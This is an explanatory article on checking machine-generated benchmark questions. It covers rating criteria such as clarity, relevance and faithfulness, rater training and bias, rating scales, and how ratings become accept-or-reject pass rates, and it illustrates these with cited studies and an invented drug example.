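# Quality control for machine-generated benchmark questions: rating clarity, relevance and faithfulness, and turning the ratings into accept or reject

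## Generated benchmark questions and the ways they are checked

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Researchers use it to test language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write replies. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Developers use these scores to track progress, and customers use them to choose between models. People used to write nearly all the questions, but language models now write many of them. To show that the generated questions are good, benchmark builders usually have people or another model rate their quality. They then sort the ratings into acceptable and unacceptable and publish the share of questions that passed.

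The unit that is generated and checked is the item, which consists of a question, its answer key (the answer that the benchmark counts as correct), and any options or context. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) gives a complete example. The context is a short passage on French campaigns in North America in 1756 and 1757. The question is in which year French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg, the options are the four years from 1755 to 1758, and the key is 1757. Test writers call the three wrong options distractors. Other items have no options, so the model being tested answers in its own words and a second model compares that answer with the key.

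Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote the Louisbourg item with access to the passage, which the models taking the test do not see. Majurski and Matuszek base their method on this difference. Turning a fact in a passage into a question is much easier than recalling the fact, so a model can write questions that are hard for models as capable as itself.

### Why models write the questions

The plainest reason to have models write benchmark questions is money. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had models write 1,854 multiple-choice items on machine learning and finance from five textbooks for $515, or about 28 cents an item. Their experts needed about 24 minutes for each item they inspected, so checking the whole set at that pace would have taken about 740 hours. They inspected a fraction of it, as most benchmark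 builders do in this situation.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. According to *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), this happens because models come to score too high for a test to distinguish them, and because published questions get into training data, so a correct answer may only be memorized. Writing new questions from new documents avoids the second problem for a while. *OKBench* (2025) uses recent news. For *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) collected 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, which models trained earlier could not have read.

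Majurski and Matuszek think it is impractical to have experts write a benchmark for every professional field, whereas an automatic pipeline needs little more than the field's documents.

### From a document to a finished item

YourBench, an open-source tool from Hugging Face and the University of Illinois, is a good pipeline to follow step by step. In one trial it rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, from a few Wikipedia pages each. Inference cost less than $15 in total, and the rebuilt tests gave eight models the same average ranking as the originals did.

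A user supplies documents (PDFs, Word files or web pages). The software converts them to one text format, and a vision model adds descriptions of any pictures. Models tend to overlook things in long texts, so the software cuts each document into chunks. Once a chunk reaches a minimum length, the software ends it when the next sentence differs enough in meaning from the previous one or would push the chunk over a maximum length. The software also joins some randomly chosen chunks so that some questions draw on several parts of the document. A chunk such as a bare table can be hard to interpret on its own, so a model also writes a summary of the whole document.

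The writing model receives the title, the summary, a chunk or joined group of chunks, and a long prompt. The prompt tells it to analyse the text first, to ignore menus, advertisements and other debris of web pages, and to write nothing if the chunk holds nothing else. For every question the model must return:

- the question and its answer
- the question's type, such as factual, counterfactual or open-ended
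- an estimated difficulty from 1 to 10
- its reasons for choosing the question
- word-for-word quotations from the chunk that support the answer

The prompt prohibits phrases such as "according to the document", because a question should make sense to someone who does not have the document. Several different models generate questions from the same chunks, since each tends to produce different kinds, and all the questions go into one pool.

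Two automatic filters then remove some of the questions. The first searches the chunk for each quotation, allowing for small differences in spelling, and scores how closely it matches. Shashidhar and colleagues keep an item only if its quotations average above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The second filter groups questions with very similar meanings, keeps one from each group, and gives it extra weight in the final scoring based on the group's size.

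The quotation filter checks that the quoted words occur in the chunk, but not whether they have anything to do with the answer. One item, drawn from a news story, asked how many children a woman had. The answer, four, was correct, but the supporting quotation was a sentence from the story about her optimism. The item passed the filter because the quotation matched the text, but human raters marked it invalid.

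For this last check, Shashidhar and colleagues drew 2,000 questions, spread across writing models, document types, difficulty levels and question types. Three of their twenty trained annotators judged each question and could see the chunk, the summary, the answer and the quotations. They marked a question valid if it was clear, could be answered from the text shown and made sense in context, and the majority decided. On average, about 85% were valid, but the rate varied widely between the models that wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3 mini reached 96% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B reached 81%. However, o3 mini's questions were also the least varied and Qwen's the most, so o3 mini's high rate may partly reflect safe, routine questions.

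### What goes wrong

An, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, used free versions of commercial models to write quizzes for two data science courses. About two thirds of the questions fell short, so they had to request at least fifteen to get five they could use. They sorted the failures into twelve kinds. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, checked existing benchmarks against nineteen item-writing rules from education research. Together, these two papers and the YourBench raters provide real examples of all the main defects.

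| Defect | Example | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | A question asks what data structure usually contains "the features", which could mean the names of the variables or their values. | An and colleagues |
| Off-topic content | A quiz on a programming lecture asks about `arr.rank`, which the lecture never mentioned. | An and colleagues |
| Key without support in the source | The key says that a child's death did much to strengthen opposition to a bill; the news report describes the testimony about it, not that effect. | Shashidhar and colleagues |
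| Two correct options | A question asks how much an atomic number changes; the key is "zero", and another option is "does not change". | Balepur and colleagues |
| No correct option | A question asks for part of a small array of numbers, and all four options get it wrong. | An and colleagues |
| Answer in the question | A question asks for the name of the engine described in the section "What is Spark?"; the key is "Spark". | An and colleagues |

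Of these defects, a giveaway raises scores, while a second correct option lowers them because some models choose it and are marked wrong.

The problems also do not all fall under the headings that raters use most often, which cover only the first three rows of the table. Clarity concerns whether a reader can tell what the item asks, relevance whether it tests the intended topic, and faithfulness whether the source supports the question and its answer key. The atomic-number item could score well on all three, since its question is plain, its topic is right and "zero" is correct. A rater would notice the problem only by reading the other options carefully.

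Better prompts prevent some defects. In *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a direct request often produces questions that refer to a passage the reader cannot see, or that have no standard answer. They therefore told the model to name everything explicitly and avoid pronouns and phrases such as "mentioned in the article".

Using a model to revise questions can introduce new defects. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, added distractors written by a model. Balepur and colleagues, using models to judge the items, found that the share with a distractor that was also a correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. They also asked three models to fix flawed items from another benchmark, and between 56% and 68% of the revised items, depending on the model, had a new error.

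### Screening and auditing

To catch such defects, a benchmark builder can screen the questions by having every candidate rated and discarding those that fail. Alternatively, the builder can audit the set by having a sample rated to estimate the quality of the whole. Screening and auditing support different claims, but readers can seldom tell from headings like "human validation" or "manual verification" which one took place.

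*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used models and then human annotators to screen 1,964 model-written candidate questions in Korean. A separate model call checked each question against eleven criteria, and a weaker model tried to answer it, since a correct answer suggested that the question was too easy. Only 623 questions passed this stage, many of them after revision. Human annotators then rated 301 of these as pass, borderline or fail on five criteria, and a question was kept only if every annotator passed it on every criterion. At the first attempt 252 questions met this standard, and another 35 met it after revision, for a total of 287. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark on sports and health coaching, uses a similar process in which a model rates each item and flags problems, items of moderate or high risk are removed automatically, and experts approve, revise or reject the rest.

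Screening establishes that particular people checked each published item against particular criteria and passed it, but it does not measure how many defects remain. Every item in the final set passed by construction, so the 100% pass rate carries no information about those defects. The share of candidates that survived, about 15% for Kim and colleagues, does not measure them either, because it depends on the generator, the strictness of the checks and, here, the 322 candidates that never reached an annotator. The rule that every annotator must agree was also weaker for 70 of the questions, which had only one annotator because time and money were limited.

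An audit supports a claim about the set as a whole. In *CreativeBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks, three experts reviewed 300 randomly selected items and found 89.1% of them valid, and the paper concludes from this that its automated construction is reliable. Generalizing from the sample to the set is legitimate, within sampling error, when the finished items are sampled at random. But the audit doesn't remove invalid items outside the sample. If the rate is similar among the rest, roughly one in nine of them is invalid and still counts towards every model's score.

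Islam and colleagues had a model verify every candidate during generation, and experts then worked through a random sample of about a tenth of the finished items themselves. The experts found 3 wrong answer keys among 100 items on machine learning, and none among 80 on corporate finance and 22 on personal finance. The 3% error rate for machine learning suggests about 26 more wrong keys among the 870 machine learning items outside the sample.

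The same experts also checked questions that at least one of two leading models had missed, reasoning that a wrong key makes a capable model appear to fail. They found 1 wrong key in 15 questions, 0 in 47 and 1 in 26. This is a sensible way to find wrong keys, but it cannot show how common they are in the whole benchmark, because the questions checked were not a random sample of it.

### From ratings to a pass rate

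The YourBench annotators marked each question valid or invalid. Many builders use graded scales instead. Zheng and colleagues had two raters score about 150 of their 16,669 generated items from 1 to 5 on ambiguity, correctness of the answer key, solvability and format, and flag fatal flaws separately. In *PARSE* (2026), a Persian benchmark, three native speakers scored each of 1,080 items from 1 to 5 for ambiguity, readability and correctness. Majurski and Matuszek used a language model, called an LLM judge in this role, to score the correctness of the answers from 1 to 10.

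A single score of this kind is a Likert rating. Its scale is ordinal, meaning the points have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. For example, the step from 2 to 3 might separate a broken question from a usable one, while the step from 4 to 5 separates a good question from a slightly more polished one.

The builder has to combine the scores of several raters, and often of several criteria, into one result for each item. The builder then binarises the results, or turns them into accept and reject, by setting a cut-off, the lowest score that counts as acceptable. Suppose three raters score an item's clarity 5, 5 and 2, and the cut-off is 4. The average is exactly 4, so the item passes. It also passes if the builder applies the cut-off to each rater's score and lets the majority decide, but it fails if all three raters must accept it.

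Finally, the builder reports the pass rate, which is the share of rated items (or sometimes of single judgments) that are accepted. The pass rate can vary widely with the criteria used. On a sample of 200 questions from *OKBench*, the average pass rate was 92% when only clarity counted and 66% when the questions also had to be fresh, meaning that older knowledge would not be enough to answer them.

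Readers of a benchmark paper mostly want to know the defect rate, the true share of flawed items. Rejections are evidence about it, but raters miss some flaws and object to some sound questions. Two annotators judged the same 40 OKBench questions, and they never both called the same question ambiguous. When only one annotator objects, the pass rate doesn't show whether that annotator found a real ambiguity or misread the question.

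## What clarity, relevance and faithfulness mean for a question

A pass rate is informative only if readers know which property the raters judged. A question is clear if a competent reader would interpret it in only one way. It is relevant if it serves the purpose of the test, which may be to measure knowledge of a topic, a skill or the grasp of a principle. It is faithful if its source supports both the question and the answer key.

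### One passage, four questions

Suppose a model is writing items for a benchmark on how well medical treatments work. It receives a short passage about an invented drug, Lorvanex. In the passage's eight-week trial, adults with frequent headaches who took Lorvanex had 20% fewer headaches than those who took a placebo. The table gives one good item on this passage and three flawed ones.

| Version | Question | Key | Fails on |
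|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | In its eight-week trial, by what percentage did Lorvanex reduce the number of headaches compared with a placebo? | 20% | Nothing |
| Vague | In its eight-week trial, how much better did people do on Lorvanex than on a placebo? | 20% | Clarity |
| Off-target | How many weeks did the trial of Lorvanex against a placebo last? | 8 | Relevance |
| Unsupported | In its eight-week trial, what percentage of the people who took Lorvanex stopped having headaches? | 20% | Faithfulness |

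In the vague item, "better" could refer to how many headaches people had, how painful they were, or how many people improved. A model that could report all of the trial's results correctly might still answer with the figure for pain and be marked wrong.

The off-target item is easy to understand and its key is right, but a model can get the length of a trial right and still be wrong about whether the drug works. The same item would be relevant in a benchmark on clinical trial design.

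The unsupported item turns a fall in the number of headaches into a share of people cured. Everyone who took the drug could have had slightly fewer headaches without anyone being cured.

### What the rater needs to see

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) collects 111 quality criteria from published evaluations of language software and sorts them by what a rater needs besides the text: nothing, the input the software worked from, a target text, or something outside the system. A rater can judge clarity from the text alone but needs the input to judge faithfulness. Judging relevance to a test's purpose requires something outside the system, because the rater can't tell from the passage about Lorvanex what the benchmark is for.

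Belz and colleagues also offer standard wording for rating questions, which begins "To what degree is this text" and continues with the property. Adapted to test items, the questions might be:

- Clarity: "To what degree is it clear what this question asks?" The rater sees the item alone.
- Relevance: "To what degree does this item test knowledge of how well treatments work?" The rater sees the item and a written description of what the benchmark should test.
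- Faithfulness: "To what degree does the passage support this question and its answer key?" The rater sees the item and the passage.

Raters who can see the source passage can miss that a question is unclear. In *QGEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024) had three annotators score 3,000 questions from 1 to 3 on seven criteria, with the passage and the answer in view. Under their guidelines, a question that is not very clear still earns a 2 for clarity if the passage reveals what it means. Someone who has just read the figure of 20% fewer headaches will know what "better" means in the vague Lorvanex item. A model tested without the passage won't have that help, so raters should score clarity before they see the passage.

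Showing a rater too little is just as risky, particularly if the answer key is missing. One QGEval passage describes how, in 1754, a British governor sent 40 men to build a fort, while the French governor, Duquesne, sent forces to relieve an officer. The generated question asked how many men Duquesne sent, and the supplied answer was 40. The annotators gave the question full marks on six criteria, including consistency with the passage, and the lowest score on the seventh, which is whether the supplied answer fits the question.

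This kind of error was also the most common. Fu and colleagues examined 100 generated questions and found defects in 42. In nearly half of those, the answer did not match the question. Models from 2023 and earlier wrote the questions, so the rates are dated, but the result shows why a faithfulness rating has to cover the answer key as well as the question.

Raters also need to know how much support is enough. Belz and colleagues distinguish consistency with the input, which may only require avoiding contradictions, from the absence of additions, which requires leaving out anything the input does not contain. The unsupported Lorvanex item would pass a test for contradictions, because the passage does not rule out that 20% of people stopped having headaches.

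However, a ban on all additions would reject some good questions. *EQG-RACE* (2020), which describes a system for writing exam questions, includes a question by a human expert that relies on the United States being a western country. The passage does not mention this, yet the paper rates the expert's question above the system's. A workable rule is that a question may draw on common knowledge, but its correct answer must follow from the source.

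Unlike the defects in the Lorvanex examples, real defects usually affect more than one criterion. In *ErrEval*'s (2026) scheme for evaluating generated questions, vague wording can lower the scores for clarity, answerability from the passage, and the match between question and answer. A rater who reads "how much better" may reasonably doubt whether the passage supports "20%". Adding up the failures under each criterion would therefore count some flawed items more than once.

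### Cases at the boundary

An item can be faithful to its passage and still be false. Suppose the researchers find a mistake in their data and correct the 20% to 12%. The sound Lorvanex item still agrees with its passage, but a model that has learned the corrected figure will be marked wrong. Belz and colleagues distinguish relative factual accuracy, which treats whatever the source states as fact, from factual truth, which concerns the real world. Faithfulness is a form of relative factual accuracy, so a rater who has only the passage can't find the mistake. The builder could check the key against other sources. The builder could instead change the question to ask what figure the trial's original report gave. That would make the key true again, but the item would then test memory of a superseded report.

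Clear, faithful questions can still be trivial. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) ask a model about news events from successive weeks to estimate when its training data ends. They had a model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports. One was about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The holiday's name is Spanish for "fifth of May", so a model can answer without any news from 2021.

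This item isn't relevant, because the benchmark should test knowledge that a model could get only from recent data, and the item doesn't. A rater who checked only the topic might still call it relevant, since it concerns an event in the right week. Pęzik and colleagues reviewed all the candidates by hand and kept the 1,713 that were specific to a time and hard to predict. To catch items that match only the topic, raters need a description of the benchmark's purpose that explains what a correct answer should demonstrate, as well as naming the subject.

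The benchmark's purpose also determines whether it matters that a model can answer a question without the source. Zhang and colleagues had two models write questions from Wikipedia passages, then had a model answer them with and without the passage. Without it, the model still answered about three quarters of the questions properly. This is not a defect in a benchmark of medical knowledge, which is meant to measure what models have already learned. But in a reading test, which supplies the passage, such a question may measure memory instead of reading and so fail on relevance. Raters can't tell just by reading a question whether a model can answer it without the passage, so the builder has to run models without the passage to find out.

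Some ambiguities are visible only to an expert, and even the sound Lorvanex item may have one. Suppose people in both groups averaged 25 headaches in the eight weeks before the trial. During the trial, the placebo group averaged 20 and the Lorvanex group 16. The key is correct because 16 is 20% less than 20. But a headache specialist might compare each group with its own starting level. Headaches would then have fallen by 36% on Lorvanex and 20% on the placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points, so the specialist could hesitate between two answers.

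Clarity is defined in terms of a competent reader, which for a medical benchmark means someone who knows how trials report results. The specialist's objection therefore counts even if most raters do not share it. Asking what percentage fewer headaches people had on Lorvanex than on the placebo would remove the problem.

### What the three criteria leave out

An item such as the atomic-number question can be clear, relevant and faithful and still have two correct options, so many builders separately check that each item has only one correct answer. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) shows why clarity checks are not enough.

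In *SATA-BENCH*, the tested model has to select every correct option, so the answer key is a set of options. Five annotators first checked each question for ambiguous information. Reviewers then examined the remaining 1,650 questions alongside the reference answer and four models' answers. They still discarded 47 for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for other quality problems, almost 6% in all.

Multiple-choice items also need plausible distractors. If the other options for the Lorvanex item were 0%, 100% and 250%, a model could find the correct answer by elimination. To notice this, a rater has to read the options and try to answer without knowing the trial.

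Difficulty is another common addition, but unlike clarity and the other criteria, more of it is not always better. Belz and colleagues class complexity as a feature for which either end of the scale may be preferable. The builder therefore has to decide how hard an item should be before judging whether a difficulty score of 5 is good or bad.

Basic criteria may also do little to separate good question writers from better ones. In QGEval, the five best and five worst writers differed significantly only in how well the answers fitted the questions. Fu and colleagues suggest also rating whether a question covers key content, is novel and encourages deeper thought.

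Realism matters most when an item simulates a situation. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates scenarios that test whether AI agents act safely when they carry out tasks with software tools. Two annotators rated how plausible and coherent each scenario was, whether it matched its assigned risk category (a form of relevance), and whether the tools suited the task. The annotators did not score clarity separately, but unclear roles or tasks were among the problems they noted most often.

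Completeness can refer to a single item or to the whole set. An item is complete if it contains everything needed to answer it, such as units, dates and definitions. A set is complete if it covers the material, which rating items one at a time can't establish. *AURA-QG* (K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya, 2025) used software to measure how much of a document's core content a set of questions covered. When a model wrote 191 questions from an entire car manual, the manual contained answers to about 96% of them, but the set covered only about 6% of the manual's core content.

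Some criteria suit only one kind of benchmark, such as the freshness that *OKBench* requires of its news questions.

### The same word in different rubrics

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers in which people assessed computer-generated language. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 names. Grouped by what the raters actually judged, these covered only 71 distinct criteria. Some names also had several meanings, with four for "clarity" and fifteen for "fluency".

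Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that grouping criteria by similar names often merged different ones. Their example is factual correctness and factual consistency, a distinction close to the one between a true key and a faithful key.

Rubrics for questions and answers show the same variation. *BioMol-MQA* (2025), a set of questions about drugs and other molecules, defines clarity as the technical skill needed to understand a question, so higher scores mean harder questions. A human rater's scores averaged 1.22 and a model's averaged 1.75. Under the usual meaning of clarity, these low scores would suggest badly worded questions.

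| Term | Used by | What the rater judges | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Fu and colleagues | Whether the question is specific and unambiguous | Clarity |
| Clarity | *BioMol-MQA* | How much technical skill a reader needs | Difficulty |
| Relevance | Fu and colleagues | Whether the question asks for crucial information from the passage | Importance within the source |
| Relevancy | *EQG-RACE* | Whether the question relates to the passage in meaning | Match with the source's topic |
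| Relevance | Pęzik and colleagues | Whether everything in a model's reply relates to the question | Quality of the reply |
| Answerability | Fu and colleagues | Whether the passage answers the question | Part of faithfulness |
| Answerability | *EQG-RACE* | Whether the supplied answer answers the question | Match between question and key |
| Faithfulness | Pęzik and colleagues | Whether a model's reply agrees with the reference answer | Correctness of the reply |

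These differences can change whether an item is accepted. The off-target Lorvanex item does not test what the benchmark is for, but it would do well on relevancy as *EQG-RACE* defines it because it relates closely to its passage. An item about a minor detail of a trial's method could serve a benchmark on trial design well but get only a 2 for relevance in QGEval, where a 3 requires that the information be crucial to the passage.

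*LLMLagBench* uses "faithfulness" to rate the replies of the models being tested, not the items, which makes the term especially easy to misread. A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer, without using the news report behind the question, and gives 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap and 2 for full agreement. A reply of "20%" to the unsupported Lorvanex item would therefore earn a 2, even though the item is not faithful to its source. Pęzik and colleagues found that the grading model's scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 500 questions. This is good evidence that the model grades replies as people would, but the comparison did not test whether the news reports support the answer keys.

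The question that raters answered is the best guide to what their ratings mean. Belz and colleagues recommend relying on it whenever it conflicts with the criterion's name or definition. In one of their examples, researchers reported scores for "naturalness" but had asked raters whether a native speaker could have produced the text. That is a different property, since a native speaker can say something grammatical that is out of place in the conversation.

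The wording can also show that a single score mixes several properties. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty rating questions that referred to two or more criteria at once, so each rater must decide how much weight to give each criterion. Often, though, readers can't check the wording, because the papers did not include the question put to the raters for 311 of the 478 evaluations.

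## How raters assign scores

A well-worded rating question can still produce different scores depending on who answers it, what they see first and which responses the form allows. In a typical session, the builder chooses raters, trains them on items with known defects, and then shows them the real items one by one. The raters score each item on every criterion and sometimes add a comment.

### Choosing the raters

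Builders usually recruit subject experts, students or crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online). Experts and crowd workers can disagree about the same kind of text. Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, had a model write survey statements about political trust and then revise ten of them. They asked 238 crowd workers with relevant degrees and 13 experts to rate both versions from 1 to 5. Both groups found the originals clearer, but the crowd workers rated the revised statements as more specific (3.00 against 2.86), while the experts rated them as less specific (2.72 against 2.98). One expert noticed that some revised statements covered two things at once. Thirteen experts are too few to estimate the size of the gap precisely, but a builder who had asked only the crowd workers would have reached the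 opposite conclusion about specificity from one who had asked only the experts.

Subject knowledge matters most when raters judge whether a source supports an answer. In *DocHop-QA*, Park, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) generated questions from biomedical papers and recruited fifteen students and other raters with backgrounds in business, engineering and computing. Such raters can tell whether a question reads naturally, but they may miss a plausible error about a protein. In a separate check, three specialists, two of them from biomedical engineering and medical science, tried to answer 50 questions and judged 84% of them answerable.

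Even an expert may know only part of a subject. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) had eight chemists review questions about which part of a molecule explains an observed effect. One of them, a professor with over 15 years' experience, answered 94% of the questions correctly in his own area and 42% outside it. Chen and colleagues could separate the two scores because he had marked which questions fell outside his area. A rating form can ask raters to do the same.

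### Training them

Training usually starts with written guidelines, which tend to leave out awkward cases. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from earlier research in which even "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves annotators wondering about toy dogs, wolves and partly visible dogs. The earlier researchers suggest having workers look for ambiguous cases first, adding some to the instructions with correct labels, and only then starting the real labelling. For clarity ratings, one such case is the Lorvanex question that only a headache specialist could read in two ways.

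Practice items then show whether raters have understood the task. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a video benchmark, annotators completed 30 practice samples, and the researchers discussed wrong or ambiguous judgments with them before the main task. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a stricter entry test that required question writers to score 95% on tasks with known answers.

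Raters can pass a test and still become careless or change their standards later. *MultiWorldBench* therefore inspected a random 20% of every batch and had a different annotator redo the whole batch if more than 10% of the inspected judgments were wrong. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of ratings of model outputs, hid attention checks, examples built to deserve low scores, among the real material. It removed annotators who repeatedly failed them and had others redo their work. In an item review, the unsupported Lorvanex question would make a good check, since a rater who gives it full marks for faithfulness has probably not compared it with the passage.

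However, the builder decides which ratings count as correct in the practice items. If the builder has overlooked a kind of defect, raters will learn from the training to overlook it too, and their agreement will make the ratings look accurate even though they miss the defect.

### What raters see, and in what order

Raters may judge an item differently if they know that a model wrote it. *Can AI Write MCQs?* compares nursing questions written by ChatGPT and by educators. To hide who wrote each question, the researchers put all 50 into one template, with the same font and layout, and told raters nothing about the two sources. They asked raters to guess who had written each question only after the quality ratings were complete.

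The order of items matters because raters judge each item partly against the ones they have already seen, which is known as a contrast effect. A mediocre item looks good after three broken ones. The nursing study used a single random order for everyone, which kept the two kinds of question from appearing in blocks. But this meant that all raters saw each item after the same earlier ones and were tired when they reached the same last items, so their scores may agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Giving each rater a different random order avoids this.

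### The scale

Benchmark builders have used rating scales with as few as two points, as in YourBench's valid or invalid judgments, and as many as ten. A longer scale can record finer differences, but only if raters can distinguish them consistently. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short time. Extreme ratings were the most stable and middle ratings the least. Personal taste probably shifts more than a judgment made against written criteria, so the 65% figure doesn't apply directly to benchmark questions. Still, builders most need reliable scores for borderline questions, which are likely to get middle ratings.

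Elangovan and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more consistent when they choose the better of two texts than when they rate each one. This doesn't help much in checking a benchmark, because the better of two items may still be broken. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi relay advice to use five- or seven-point rating scales.

A rating scale with an odd number of points has a midpoint. In *SATA-BENCH*, raters judged the statement that the question and choices "are clearly written" and could answer "neither agree nor disagree". A rater might choose this because the item is middling, they do not understand the subject, or they do not want to think about it. Park and colleagues used a four-point scale, which has no midpoint, so an undecided rater has to choose one side. The resulting score is usable but hides the rater's doubt. A separate "cannot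 judge" option records that doubt without confusing it with middling quality.

*OKBench* raters who were unsure had to make their best guess and explain the uncertainty in a comment. One comment exposed a gap in the freshness criterion that a score alone would not have shown. The rater found freshness hard to judge because the details of a Senate bill may have been online since May, although newspapers did not cover it until the vote in July.

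Labels tell raters what each score means. *SATA-BENCH* labels all five points, but only with degrees of agreement, so two raters can see the same small flaw and choose different points. Chen and colleagues tie a score of 3 for ambiguity to something more concrete, a genuine scientific debate about the main cause of an effect. A four-point clarity scale could do this for every score:

| Score | Label |
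|---|---|
| 4 | The question has one reading, and I saw it at once. |
| 3 | The question has one reading, but I had to reread it. |
| 2 | A competent reader could take the question in two ways. |
| 1 | I cannot tell what the question asks. |

Abeysinghe and Circi labelled only scores 1, 3 and 5, giving people who rated a chatbot's answers worked examples of each and leaving them to decide what 2 and 4 meant. Their one expert and one novice scored the answers quite differently, but with only two raters we can't tell whether more examples would have helped. None of these studies compared a fully labelled scale with a partly labelled version of the same scale. The main argument for labelling every point is that two raters may otherwise mean different things by a 2.

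### How scores become distorted

Some raters are lenient and others severe. In *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance*, three reviewers looked for flaws in 173 questions from medical exams. One, a trainee, found 93% of the flaws the group recorded. The trainee may have been too strict, or the others may have missed real flaws. The counts alone don't show which, so someone has to look at the flagged questions again.

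Statisticians can estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the influences on a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for people who take a test. Adapted to the rating of items, it is:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives score *k* instead of the score just below it. On the right, θ is the item's quality, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, λ is the rater's severity, and τ is the extra difficulty of reaching score *k*. Suppose an average rater is three times as likely to give an item a 4 as a 3. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the odds fall by a factor of about 2.7, so a 4 is only slightly more likely than a 3. The model can estimate severity only if raters score some of the same items. Otherwise,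 a rater's low scores could equally mean that the rater received worse items.

Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. A rater with this habit gives nearly everything a 3 or a 4, including the attention checks that deserve a 1. The formula above uses the same thresholds between scores for all raters, so it will not detect the habit unless the analyst estimates separate thresholds for each rater. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found that language models and people differed in central tendency as well as in severity.

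Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. On a form like *SATA-BENCH*'s, where agreement means the item is good, it raises the scores of both sound and flawed items.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a question affects its scores on separate criteria. A rater who likes a question's topic may also give it high marks for clarity and faithfulness. One sign is that a rater's scores on different criteria rise and fall together, but this isn't proof, because real defects such as vague wording also lower several scores at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, therefore looks for halo in the residuals, the parts of the scores that remain after a Rasch model has accounted for influences such as essay quality and rater severity.

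For machine-written items, the most worrying halo effect comes from fluent prose. Elangovan and colleagues draw on psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read. Language models write smoothly even when they are wrong, so a rater may score a polished item high on faithfulness even if its key is bad. Elangovan and colleagues recommend breaking a text into single facts and checking each one. For the unsupported Lorvanex item, a rater would check whether the passage describes an eight-week trial, whether it gives a figure of 20%, and whether that figure refers to people who stopped having headaches. The item fails the last check.

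### Changing the form to reduce distortion

Paired statements can counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Adhikari and colleagues wrote two statements for each of four criteria (clarity, bias, relevance and specificity), one positive and one reversed. For clarity, raters said how much they agreed that a survey statement "is clear" and that it "is ambiguous". Before the task, raters read a description and an example of each criterion and answered a test question about it. The eight rating statements appeared in random order. The researchers then reversed the scores on the negative statements, so that a 4 became a 2, and averaged each pair.

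Because one of the two clarity statements is reverse-scored, a rater who answers 4 to both averages 3 instead of 4. This prevents a habit of agreeing from raising the score, but the result looks the same as that of a rater who chose the midpoint twice, so it is worth keeping both answers and checking for raters who often contradict themselves.

The two statements must also be true opposites. The relevance pair was "is relevant to" the topic and "has no connection to" it. A marginally relevant question fits neither description, so a careful rater would disagree with both statements, and disagreeing with the second would raise the question's score. Adhikari and colleagues compared versions of survey statements, not forms with and without pairs, so their results do not show how much pairing helps. Pairing also doubles the number of answers raters must give.

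A staged rubric deals with a different problem: raters can't sensibly judge the relevance or faithfulness of a question that they do not understand. Scaria, Chenna and Subramani (2024), in *Automated Educational Question Generation at Different Bloom's Skill Levels*, used one when two experienced teachers rated 2,550 data science questions. The models that wrote the questions, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, but the form is still useful. The teachers went through nine points in this order:

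1. Can you understand the question? If not, stop.
2. Is it on the topic, grammatical and clear? If it is not clear, stop.
3. If it is only "more or less" clear, can you rephrase it? Use the new version from here on.
4. Can students answer it with the information given? If not, stop.
5. Is it central to the topic, and would you use it in your course? If either answer is no, stop.
6. Which level of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills from remembering to creating, does it test?

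Stopping once a question fails on clarity saves time and prevents one vague phrase from lowering every later score, but the later scores then cover only the clear questions. Suppose 20 of 100 questions fail on clarity and 76 of the remaining 80 are answerable. The answerability rate is then 95%, but only 76% of all the questions are known to be both clear and answerable. Raters also don't record wrong answer keys for questions that fail on clarity.

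Both teachers rated 78% of the questions as high quality, but a question could qualify after a teacher had reworded it. A benchmark builder who used this rule would have to publish the reworded version, because the rating doesn't apply to the original.

Park and colleagues had fifteen raters score 50 question-and-answer sets from 1 to 4 on how natural the question was, how relevant the supporting extracts were, and whether the extracts together gave a full answer. Raters had to add a comment to every low rating. These comments let the benchmark's builder distinguish a real defect from a misreading and make the item easier to repair.

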